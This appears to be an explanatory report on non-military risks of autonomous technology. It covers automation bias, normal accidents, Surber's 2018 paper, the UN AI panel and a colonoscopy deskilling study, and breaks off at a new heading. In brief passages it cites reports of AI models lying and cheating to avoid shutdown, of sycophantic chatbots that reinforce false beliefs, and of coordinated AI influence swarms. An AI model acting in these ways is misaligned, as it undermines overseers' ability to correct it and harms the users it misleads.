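# The risks of autonomous technology in peacetime, apart from its use as a weapon

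## What autonomous technology is, and what can go wrong without weapons

Autonomous technology is machinery or software that chooses its next action in situations its makers did not fully foresee, with little or no human involvement. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, program code or payment services. Much of the diplomatic debate about this technology concerns war. Since 2014 states have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have yet to agree on a definition.

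Similar technology is used in hospitals, welfare offices and financial markets, and on city streets, where it can do harm even though nobody uses it as a weapon. People may come to depend on a system so heavily that giving it up becomes very difficult or impossible. Officials may approve decisions they have not examined, and a fault in one program may spread to others before anyone can stop it.

### Automation and autonomy

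An ordinary toaster heats for the time set on its dial and then switches off, whether it holds a thick slice, a thin slice or nothing. This is automation, which means carrying out a fixed rule without a person. Far more complex systems are also automated when they carry out a fixed rule, even if they could adapt.

A self-driving car in a traffic jam has to handle situations that no engineer wrote a specific rule for. For example, a van blocks the lane ahead while a motorcycle squeezes past on the left and another driver waves somebody in. The car's software estimates what the others are about to do, chooses between waiting, creeping forward and changing lanes, and a moment later chooses again. The software selects each movement itself, although people trained it and chose the destination.

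There is no sharp line between these two examples. Cruise control holds a speed, while adaptive cruise control also keeps its distance from the car in front. A driverless taxi handles a whole trip, though perhaps only in districts that its operator has mapped. Autonomy also varies by task within one machine, since a taxi may pick its lane but not its destination. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the source of a risk as a spectrum from humans to AI, with many levels of autonomy between them. The word "autonomy" is awkward because in philosophy it means a person's capacity to act on her own values and reasons. The 2018 policy paper in the next section questions its use for machines.

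Fixed rules and autonomous systems can cause harm in different ways. A careful reader of a fixed rule can often work out in advance whom it will treat badly, and the danger is that nobody does so before the rule is applied to a million people. With an autonomous system, even someone who studies the design carefully may be unable to predict what it will do on a particular street or in a particular market.

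### The person in the loop

Engineers describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, as when a loan officer signs off every refusal that a program proposes. A human on the loop can only watch and intervene, like a safety driver with her hands near the wheel. A human out of the loop has no practical chance to intervene. This can be true even of someone with a stop button, if the program they are watching places and cancels orders within milliseconds.

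Requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions does not guarantee human control either. Suppose a clerk must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the machine errs once in 200 cases, only two decisions a day are wrong, and almost all her checks find no error. She has good reason to check less, and after some months she may hardly check at all.

Psychologists call the resulting habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. A spelling checker can cause both errors. A writer accepts a wrong correction because the program proposed it, and overlooks "form" where she meant "from" because the program did not underline it. Deskilling, the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the work, makes the problem worse over time, since the person checking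 for the machine's mistakes gets less practice in the work she has to judge.

### How small faults become large ones

So far the harm may stay with one clerk and her cases. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connected parts and disables a whole system, such as a market. Banking supplies the standard example: one bank cannot pay its debts, its creditors run short in turn, and banks that made no mistake of their own go under. Many parts can also fail at the same moment because they all rely on one thing, say a single data centre. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "systemic risk" more loosely. Chin lists help with chemical and biological weapons among its examples.)

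The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopaedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including the design, the operators and the safeguards. His theory focuses on how the parts connect, which he describes by two properties.

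One is complexity. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a page from a US health agency's patient-safety site, calls a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect on a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one stage can spread to the other.

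The other property is tight coupling, which means that parts of a system are connected so directly and quickly that a fault spreads before people can step in. A tightly coupled process allows no delay, little slack and few substitutes. *Book Review*, a commentary on Perrow's book, judges speed relative to human thought, so a system in which everything happens slowly by that standard is not tightly coupled.

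Complexity and tight coupling are independent. In Perrow's example, a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another dean can stand in for an absent one and staff can reverse a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, everyone understands why, though nobody can stop the water. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so two or three small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and spread through the plant. Perrow calls the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the structure of the system and trying harder will not rule it out, not because it happens often.

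At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made the situation worse. More than half the core melted, and the person who finally saw what was wrong had arrived two hours into the accident.

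Perrow's theory applies to autonomous technology in two ways. Software that reacts to other software in milliseconds couples the parts of a system more tightly, which excludes people from decisions even where no one chose to exclude them. It also worsens a dilemma that Perrow found in risky organisations. Fast processes require decisions fixed centrally and in advance, but unexpected interactions require someone on the spot who can recognise that something is odd. A program written at headquarters meets the first need well but the second badly. Perrow named global financial markets and software failures among the newer candidates for his theory.

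By Perrow's own count, most accidents are not the "normal" kind his theory describes. A component fails, often because managers were pressing for output, and better management could have prevented the accident. He counts Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among these avoidable accidents. Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents* nevertheless uses Chernobyl to illustrate his point that added precautions can create new kinds of accident, because tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Proponents of a rival theory, High Reliability Theory, hold that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep the systems Perrow describes safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found Perrow's the better of the two.

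*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the more basic objection that the theory is hard to refute. Years without an accident do not disprove it, since one may still happen, and an investigator can often draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given event does or does not count. This is a serious problem for using the theory to predict accidents, but less so for using it to describe a particular failure, provided that the investigator sets the boundary first and looks for an ordinary broken part before blaming the system as a whole.

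### Peacetime risk and its borders

A peacetime risk to society, then, is a risk of harm that extends beyond one user or firm and arises without anyone using the technology to attack. This excludes a robot vacuum cleaner scratching its owner's floor, because the harm affects only one user. It also excludes someone deliberately flying a drone into a crowd, even in peacetime, because that is an attack.

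Both parts of the definition have counterparts in the literature. Chin separates "internalized" harms, which stay with the people involved in an activity, from harms that spill over to third parties, and avoids the term "threat modelling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Whether harm reaches third parties would be a poor test by itself, since Chin classes chemical, biological and nuclear risks as internalized, which is hard to reconcile with the mass deaths in the same description. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offer a usable way to separate out weapons. They put harm that requires a human to wield AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could equally come from misuse, misaligned goals or accident under dangerous capabilities, though they note that the two categories overlap in practice.

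Disinformation is one case that is hard to classify as either a weapon or a peacetime risk. A government that floods another country's networks with fabricated news is attacking it, even though no one fires a shot. A chatbot that invents a medical fact is not attacking anyone. A recommendation program that spreads a deliberate lie because it holds people's attention falls in between, since the lie's author meant harm but the program's operator did not. Deliberate campaigns belong with weapons, and falsehoods spread without intent to harm belong with peacetime risks, but a single post can be part of both.

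Policing is harder to classify. Face recognition that leads officers to arrest the wrong man does peacetime harm, through error and too much trust in the match. If a government uses the same cameras, and possibly the same software, to hunt down its critics, the system has become a means of attack on them. The classification depends on who is using the system, against whom and under what legal limits, and people will disagree about many real police forces.

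### How the literature sorts the risks

The broadest attempt to classify such risks is a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted every risk they could find from existing classifications of AI risk. The first version drew on 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

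Slattery and colleagues also coded each risk by cause. They attribute 42% of the risks to a decision or action of an AI system and 38% to humans, with the rest mixed or unclear. Intended and unintended outcomes each account for 35%. The most common combination is deliberate human action after a system has gone into use (18% of risks), followed by unintended results of an AI system's actions at the same stage (14%).

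Several subdomains matter most for peacetime. Overreliance means trusting a system beyond its abilities or coming to depend on it. Loss of human agency occurs when individuals delegate important decisions to these systems, or when organisations hand over control to cut costs or keep up with competitors. Power centralisation occurs when money and influence gather around those who own the strongest systems. The database also uses this category for cases where an automated system wrongly excludes people from welfare or insurance.

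Multi-agent risk arises when autonomous systems interact, even though each may be safe alone. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment with driving models, some trained on American and some on Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. All the models had the goal of clearing a path, but they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
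|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 4% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (for comparison) | 60% | 5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks come up in more documents than any of the four. The figure for multi-agent risk is low partly because the topic is new. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* records that the topic was added when the collection had grown to 65 documents.

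These shares measure how much attention each harm receives, not how likely or severe it is. Slattery and colleagues did not try to record likelihood or severity, but Saeri and colleagues later asked 272 experts to estimate them. The shares are also skewed because the database leaves out classifications that cover a single sector or a single type of risk. It therefore includes little of the specialist work on medicine or finance, where much of the evidence on peacetime harm lies. The database also covers only AI, although a system that follows a fixed rule without AI can do a great deal of damage.

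The cases that follow cover different risks. The 2018 paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation surveys peacetime threats in general. The Polish colonoscopy study concerns skills lost through overreliance. Robodebt, Australia's automated debt collection, shows a fixed rule operating under nominal oversight. The Flash Crash of 2010 shows systemic risk among trading programs, and the San Francisco taxi stoppage of December 2025 shows one cause disrupting many machines. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows multi-agent risk. The argument about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, links lost agency to concentrated power. The Patriot missile batteries of 2003 show automation bias in the use of a weapon.

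## The 2018 ICT4Peace paper on peacetime threats

In February 2018 the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on digital technology and peace, published *Artificial Intelligence* by Regina Surber, a scientific adviser to the foundation. She wrote it while states were discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. Surber thought those talks addressed only part of the danger because they dealt with physical weapons in armed conflict. They left out police use of such weapons, software that attacks other computers, and misuse by groups other than states. They also left out her paper's main subject, what autonomous technology might do to a society at peace.

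### "Autonomy" as a word for lost control

Surber found that experts disagreed about the word "autonomous". Some would apply it even to a toaster, while others reserve it for systems that can respond to events nobody anticipated. Still others speak of degrees of autonomy. In her view, this approach recognizes that the border is blurred but does not settle where it lies.

Surber gave most weight to a different reading of "autonomous", which she took from an interview with Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich. In this reading, people call a technology autonomous when they can hardly intervene in what it does, or when they do not want to bear responsibility for the result. The word then describes what people have done more than how the machine works. She called it a "proxy term" for a trend in which people hand over control and stop taking responsibility for the results.

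Surber's argument depends on the philosophical meaning of autonomy, which ties it to responsibility. Calling a machine autonomous suggests that it governs itself, so responsibility seems to pass to it from its builder and owner. Surber thought the word could become an excuse, including for killing in war. She did not claim that machines have free will. An engineer who builds a system that may later act unpredictably has chosen to do so and could choose otherwise. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, makes control harder even for people who want it, because they cannot work out why a network produced a particular output.

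Surber concluded that a technical definition would do harm. If diplomats agreed on a list of features, such as learning or pursuing a goal, later software with features not on the list might escape the agreement. Diplomats would also spend their time on whether a given machine fits the list and lose sight of why people are giving up control. She instead proposed binding principles for research, under which engineers would develop only systems whose results people can control, and people would always be accountable for those results.

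The weak point in Helbing's reading is that "or" joins two separate problems. A trading firm may be willing to pay for every loss its program causes and still be unable to stop the program in time. It needs slower trading or a better off switch. A benefits office may be able to check every letter before posting it but fail to do it. It needs a law that makes it liable. On Surber's account both systems are autonomous, even if the office's software applies a single fixed rule. Such a broad account helps in finding harm but is a poor basis for a legal rule. Her alternative, a principle that permits only controllable systems, also needs a definition, because nobody can enforce it without a test of control. She conceded that a fixed definition might help the UN talks produce a code of conduct.

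### Mass disinformation

The first peacetime threat Surber discussed was mass disinformation. Software agents could write fake news and pose as internet trolls at almost no cost. They could tailor messages to each reader, so that people no longer had a common point of reference. They could also forge evidence. Image-generating networks already produced pictures that people could not tell from photographs, and an Adobe project called Voco could add words the speaker had never said to a recording. Surber thought courts might eventually have to refuse video and voice recordings. Her examples showed that the tools existed, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Her claim that deceptive bots outnumbered truthful ones came from a press interview.

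Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since measured AI persuasion directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they first found that AI changed attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). Since people may change an opinion without acting on it, the team ran another study with real donations to charity, and AI had the advantage there too.

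These conversations took place in text, which may have put people who persuade by speaking at a disadvantage. They also involved requests for donations, which are not disinformation. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts, collects other experiments that link persuasion to falsehood. Between 15% and 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. Further training of a finished model raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions in the prompt added up to 27%. Developers can give small, freely available models the same ability, so a campaign does not need a large budget.

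Surber wrote about bots in general, whereas recent research examines how they work together. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a malicious swarm as several AI agents that keep partly persistent identities, share information, adapt to the response they get and pursue a shared influence goal with some autonomy. This differs from a set of fake personas that human operators still largely direct. In the most advanced swarms, the agents also revise their intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

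*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that suggests such coordination takes little effort to set up. Researchers placed agents running an influence campaign among simulated ordinary users of a social network. In some runs, the campaign agents deliberated and voted on what to do. In others, they only learned which agents shared their goal, and they coordinated almost as well. Because all the users were simulated, the experiment does not measure how many real people such a campaign would convince.

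The effect on elections is harder to establish. The UN panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one case, automated phone calls used a clone of a sitting head of state's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, but one of the disputed factors was how a platform had promoted a candidate's content, which is not forgery. The panel states in one passage that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, and in another that experts dispute AI's role in the best-known cases. The second, more cautious passage fits the evidence better.

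### Automatic profiling of suspects and citizens

Surber also feared that police would leave it to software to search large datasets for people who had committed a crime or seemed likely to. She pointed to face recognition in public cameras in Russia and China, where the authorities used it to track suspected criminals and dissidents. Faulty sensors and incomplete data could cause the software to flag an innocent person, and a program trained on biased records could reproduce their bias. Profiling everyone also strains the presumption of innocence because it treats each person as a possible offender.

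Even good software can fail at this task. Suppose a program scans a million people for 100 offenders. It recognises 99 of the offenders and wrongly flags one in every hundred innocent people. The program classifies 99% of the people it scans correctly, but it flags 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those it flags is an offender.

The UN panel broadly confirms Surber's concern. It reports that AI has expanded the capacity of governments and businesses to monitor whole populations, and that biased systems often harm women, children and racial minorities. People affected by an automated decision often cannot learn how the system reached it, which makes the decision hard to challenge in court. The panel finds that the capacity for profiling has grown, but gives no error rates for police profiling and does not show how often it leads to a wrongful arrest or search.

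### Software that decides who receives treatment

Surber's most speculative threat is that if resources run short and a society has to choose whom to protect, officials who dread the choice may leave it to software. Her example was a health insurer that uses a program to decide from patients' data who receives a treatment. She called this perhaps "a dystopian idea", but noted that China was testing a score for citizens and suggested that officials could one day base such decisions on a similar score.

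The nearest measured result concerns triage, or sorting patients by urgency. The UN panel reports that an AI assistant in one country's national health app reached 93% diagnostic accuracy in first-line triage, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. At that rate, the assistant would be wrong about 7,000 of every 100,000 patients. The comparison is with other software, so it does not show whether a nurse would have done better. The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error: sending patients to a clinic unnecessarily and wrongly reassuring those who need care.

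The panel warns that clinically validated tools can fail where their makers ignored local infrastructure. It finds triage tools most promising when they support health workers within a functioning referral system. Language is one local obstacle. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

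Diagnosis is also a different task from rationing. A program that diagnosed every patient correctly would still not settle whether the last hospital bed should go to the sickest patient, the youngest or the one who arrived first. Someone has to make that choice, and Surber worried that a score would hide it. The triage result is therefore weak evidence about her scenario. Software has already done harm in the related field of public benefits, where Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed debts from recipients.

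### Are these threats really "not weaponised"?

Surber classed all three threats as "not-weaponized" technology. This label is doubtful for disinformation, since she defined fake news as misinformation that is meant to mislead. Earlier in the paper, she suggested that any intentionally harmful use of a technology may count as an autonomous weapon if nobody can trace the harm to a human "trigger". An anonymous campaign by a swarm of bots would meet that description. One article she cited on Cambridge Analytica, a company that targeted voters using their personal data, has "weaponized propaganda" in its title.

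Profiling has the same problem, since Surber's own examples included the tracking of dissidents.

Persuasive software can also do harm without an attacker. The UN panel describes chatbots that flatter their users because people prefer answers that agree with them. Such a chatbot can reinforce a false belief or encourage suicidal thoughts, and the panel links this behaviour to documented deaths.

This affects how far the newer evidence supports Surber. The research on coordinated accounts deals with deliberate campaigns, which belong with weapons even in peacetime. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an ability that both a charity and a hostile government could use. Rationing by software is the threat that best fits her heading, but she had the least evidence for it.

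### What the paper left out

Surber discussed at length how people give control away but said little about whether they could take it back. Dependence makes that difficult, because an institution that has dismissed its staff and discarded its old procedures cannot simply switch the software off. The UN panel describes the same problem for countries. A state that relies on foreign models and data centres gains access to AI but may lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

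She also considered the systems mostly one at a time. Her paper mentions that autonomous weapons might form self-organising swarms, but its chapter on peacetime does not discuss civilian programs that react to one another. Such interaction creates risks that tests of single agents cannot reveal, and the panel lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among them.

The 2018 paper mentions labour only in passing, citing Elon Musk's remark that people might need to merge with machines to remain economically valuable. There is now more evidence on jobs, but it is still mixed. The panel cites a 2025 estimate that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data from the same year showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the difference as a sign that the same technology can have different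 results under different institutions.

These omissions are surprising because the missing topics would have supported Surber's argument better than disinformation did. For example, a hospital that can no longer function without its software has a problem even if no one intended harm.

### From a proposed UN body to a scientific panel

Surber's main recommendation was a UN body for technology. It would discuss what new technologies mean for peace and security, set principles for responsible research and ensure that researchers complied. She also asked for a separate standing group of UN experts on the peacetime threats. Her other proposals included national ministers for technology, a single UN position on all the security implications of emerging technologies, and new words to replace "autonomy" and "artificial intelligence".

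She also wanted developers to publish the source code of autonomous systems, so that elected bodies could debate it as they debate a law. Her own account of deep learning weakens this idea, because reading a network's code would not explain its outputs. The risks of openness have also become clearer since then. The UN panel notes that developers cannot withdraw a powerful model after releasing it openly, and that others can remove its safeguards.

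In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a weaker expert body than the one Surber had proposed. According to the Assembly's record, members adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025), without a vote. The resolution traces the panel to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of September 2024, and does not mention Surber's proposal.

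The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce one summary report a year, with shorter briefs where needed, and present it at the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments and other parties.

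| | Body that Surber proposed | Panel that the General Assembly created |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | AI, biotechnology, 5G, molecular nanotechnology | AI |
| Scope | All implications for peace and security | Non-military domain only |
| Principles for research | Sets them | Summarises evidence without prescribing policy |
| Compliance | Ensures it | Has no such power |
| Duration | Permanent | General Assembly may review it in the session that opens in September 2027 |

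The resolution's preamble limits the mandate to civilian matters, stating that the activities of the panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this wording over successive drafts. In June 2025, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. By 24 June, the third revision stated that the resolution itself focused on that domain. The fourth revision, of 17 July, extended the limit to the panel's own activities, in almost the same words that the General Assembly later adopted. The limit does not appear among the resolution's numbered decisions, but the panel treats it as binding and leaves autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse out of its report.

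The UN handles military AI on a separate track, which includes the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). Surber had criticised the weapons talks for ignoring peacetime, whereas the new panel leaves out military uses. Neither track covers a technology that moves from one domain to the other, such as a face-recognition system that an army develops and a city police force then buys. The single UN position that Surber wanted would have had to cover both domains.

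### What the panel reports on oversight, autonomy and institutions

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, as UN News reported in *‘The science is here’*. The panel is not allowed to give governments such advice, although its statement that action on AI agents is needed comes close.

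The UN panel's findings on oversight support Surber. The panel reports that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene, whether the action can be undone and who is accountable. Surber's research principles needed such a test of control in 2018. Adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the results. The panel would assign people to the tasks where judgement matters most, such as those with high uncertainty, an ethical question or an output that no program can check. It also warns that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop", which is very close to what Surber meant by autonomy.

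The panel uses the word "autonomy" in both senses that Surber wanted to keep apart. It associates growing machine autonomy with less human oversight, and it also uses the word for people's capacity to think and choose for themselves, which chatbots may affect. Chatbots for therapy and companionship reach at least 24% of American adults. They can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does, but can also encourage overreliance and leave users open to manipulation. Surber's campaign for a new vocabulary has had little visible effect. The panel writes of "agents" throughout and describes AI models as "lying and cheating" to avoid a shutdown.

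According to the panel, the bodies that should supervise AI are weak. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Another 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but few include a way to measure whether they work.

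AI may also erode the public trust on which institutions depend. Fabricated posts can create a false impression of consensus, and the existence of deepfakes lets a guilty politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The panel is confident that these mechanisms exist but much less sure of their total effect. It lists how individual conversations with AI might affect civic life as one of the gaps in the evidence, because existing studies record single moments and do not follow people over time.

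## Loss of skill after working with AI: the Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer. Removing them in time helps prevent the disease. Some clinics now use software that analyses the video during the examination and marks anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera, judges what the software has marked and decides what to remove.

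Such software has very little autonomy, but it gives researchers a rare chance to measure deskilling in everyday work, because clinics already record what each doctor finds with and without it.

### What doctors found when the software was off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. The centres introduced the AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the software was automatically switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

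Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without the software. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

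The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Many patients have no adenomas, so even a perfect doctor would not reach 100%. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. The rate matters because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

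The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterwards, a difference of 60 patients per thousand. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 105 patients per thousand, so the true fall could be small or very large. Most adenomas never become cancerous, so 60 patients with missed adenomas does not mean 60 cancers.

The growths doctors missed after the change may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. Doctors found about 62 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per thousand examinations before the change and 63 afterwards. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. However, the study was too small to rule out a change in how often doctors found the more dangerous growths.

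### Did the software cause the fall?

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study compared two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have affected the result.

One such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have worked faster, and that alone could produce a similar fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

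Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Such an adjustment can only use what the records contain, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of the patients.

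Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Most of it came from a few doctors who had started with high rates. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points.

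*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Its search for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine found only the Polish study.

If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change within a few months for other reasons. The same argument makes it less likely that three months with the software eroded abilities built over decades. The researchers themselves suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the software was running. The difference matters because a doctor may regain her attention quickly but would need retraining to regain a lost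 skill.

Three members of the Polish team later answered several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Their reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study. The three said their work generated a hypothesis, and they called for trials to find out whether the effect was real.

### Follow-up studies in Japan and Norway

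Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre that had installed the detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others, and found that detection without the software did not decline from 2021 to 2023. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

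Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without the software but only 16 with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers pointed out that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so the software's failure to mark them would hardly explain the difference. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching had not captured. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, without the software and 72 with it, and this smaller difference fits the researchers' explanation better. The dispute concerns how doctors perform while using the software and doesn't address what they can do without it.

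*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested deskilling more directly. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more, rather than those in which the doctor found an adenoma.

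| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software was statistically significant. Their rate was also higher after its removal, but that difference largely disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

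The two studies measured unaided work at different times, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Budzyń and colleagues measured it during a period when doctors were using the software on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the software was no longer available. A temporary drop in attention would appear in the first design but might not appear in the second. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

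The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in odds (0.76 to 1.12) is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, it would not have detected a similar problem.

There is even less evidence on doctors who learn with the software from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies by trainees who had learned with the software, but it covered only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials, confirms that beginners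 find more adenomas with the software. It identifies their later performance without the software as the priority for future research.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic explanation of why automation might weaken the people who supervise it comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

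Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the process and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires practised skill and current knowledge of what the plant is doing. Operators used to get both from running the plant by hand, but the machine now does that routine work. When it fails, the operator must handle a harder situation than before with less practice.

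Supervising an automated system does not replace practice at the task itself. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Checking the machine's decisions is even harder if the company installed it because it decides faster or better than the operator. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may do well only because they learned their skills before automation, which their successors will not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, since their operators get the least practice with real faults.

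Bainbridge argued that skills fade from lack of use, and her remedies included regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. The Polish doctors had plenty of manual practice. They did 648 of their 1,382 examinations in the second period without the software, and even with it, they handled the camera and searched the bowel themselves. If Bainbridge is right, they should have lost little skill in three months, which is another reason to suspect a lapse of attention. Her argument would apply more strongly to a clinic that used the software every day for ten years.

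### Pilots and programmers

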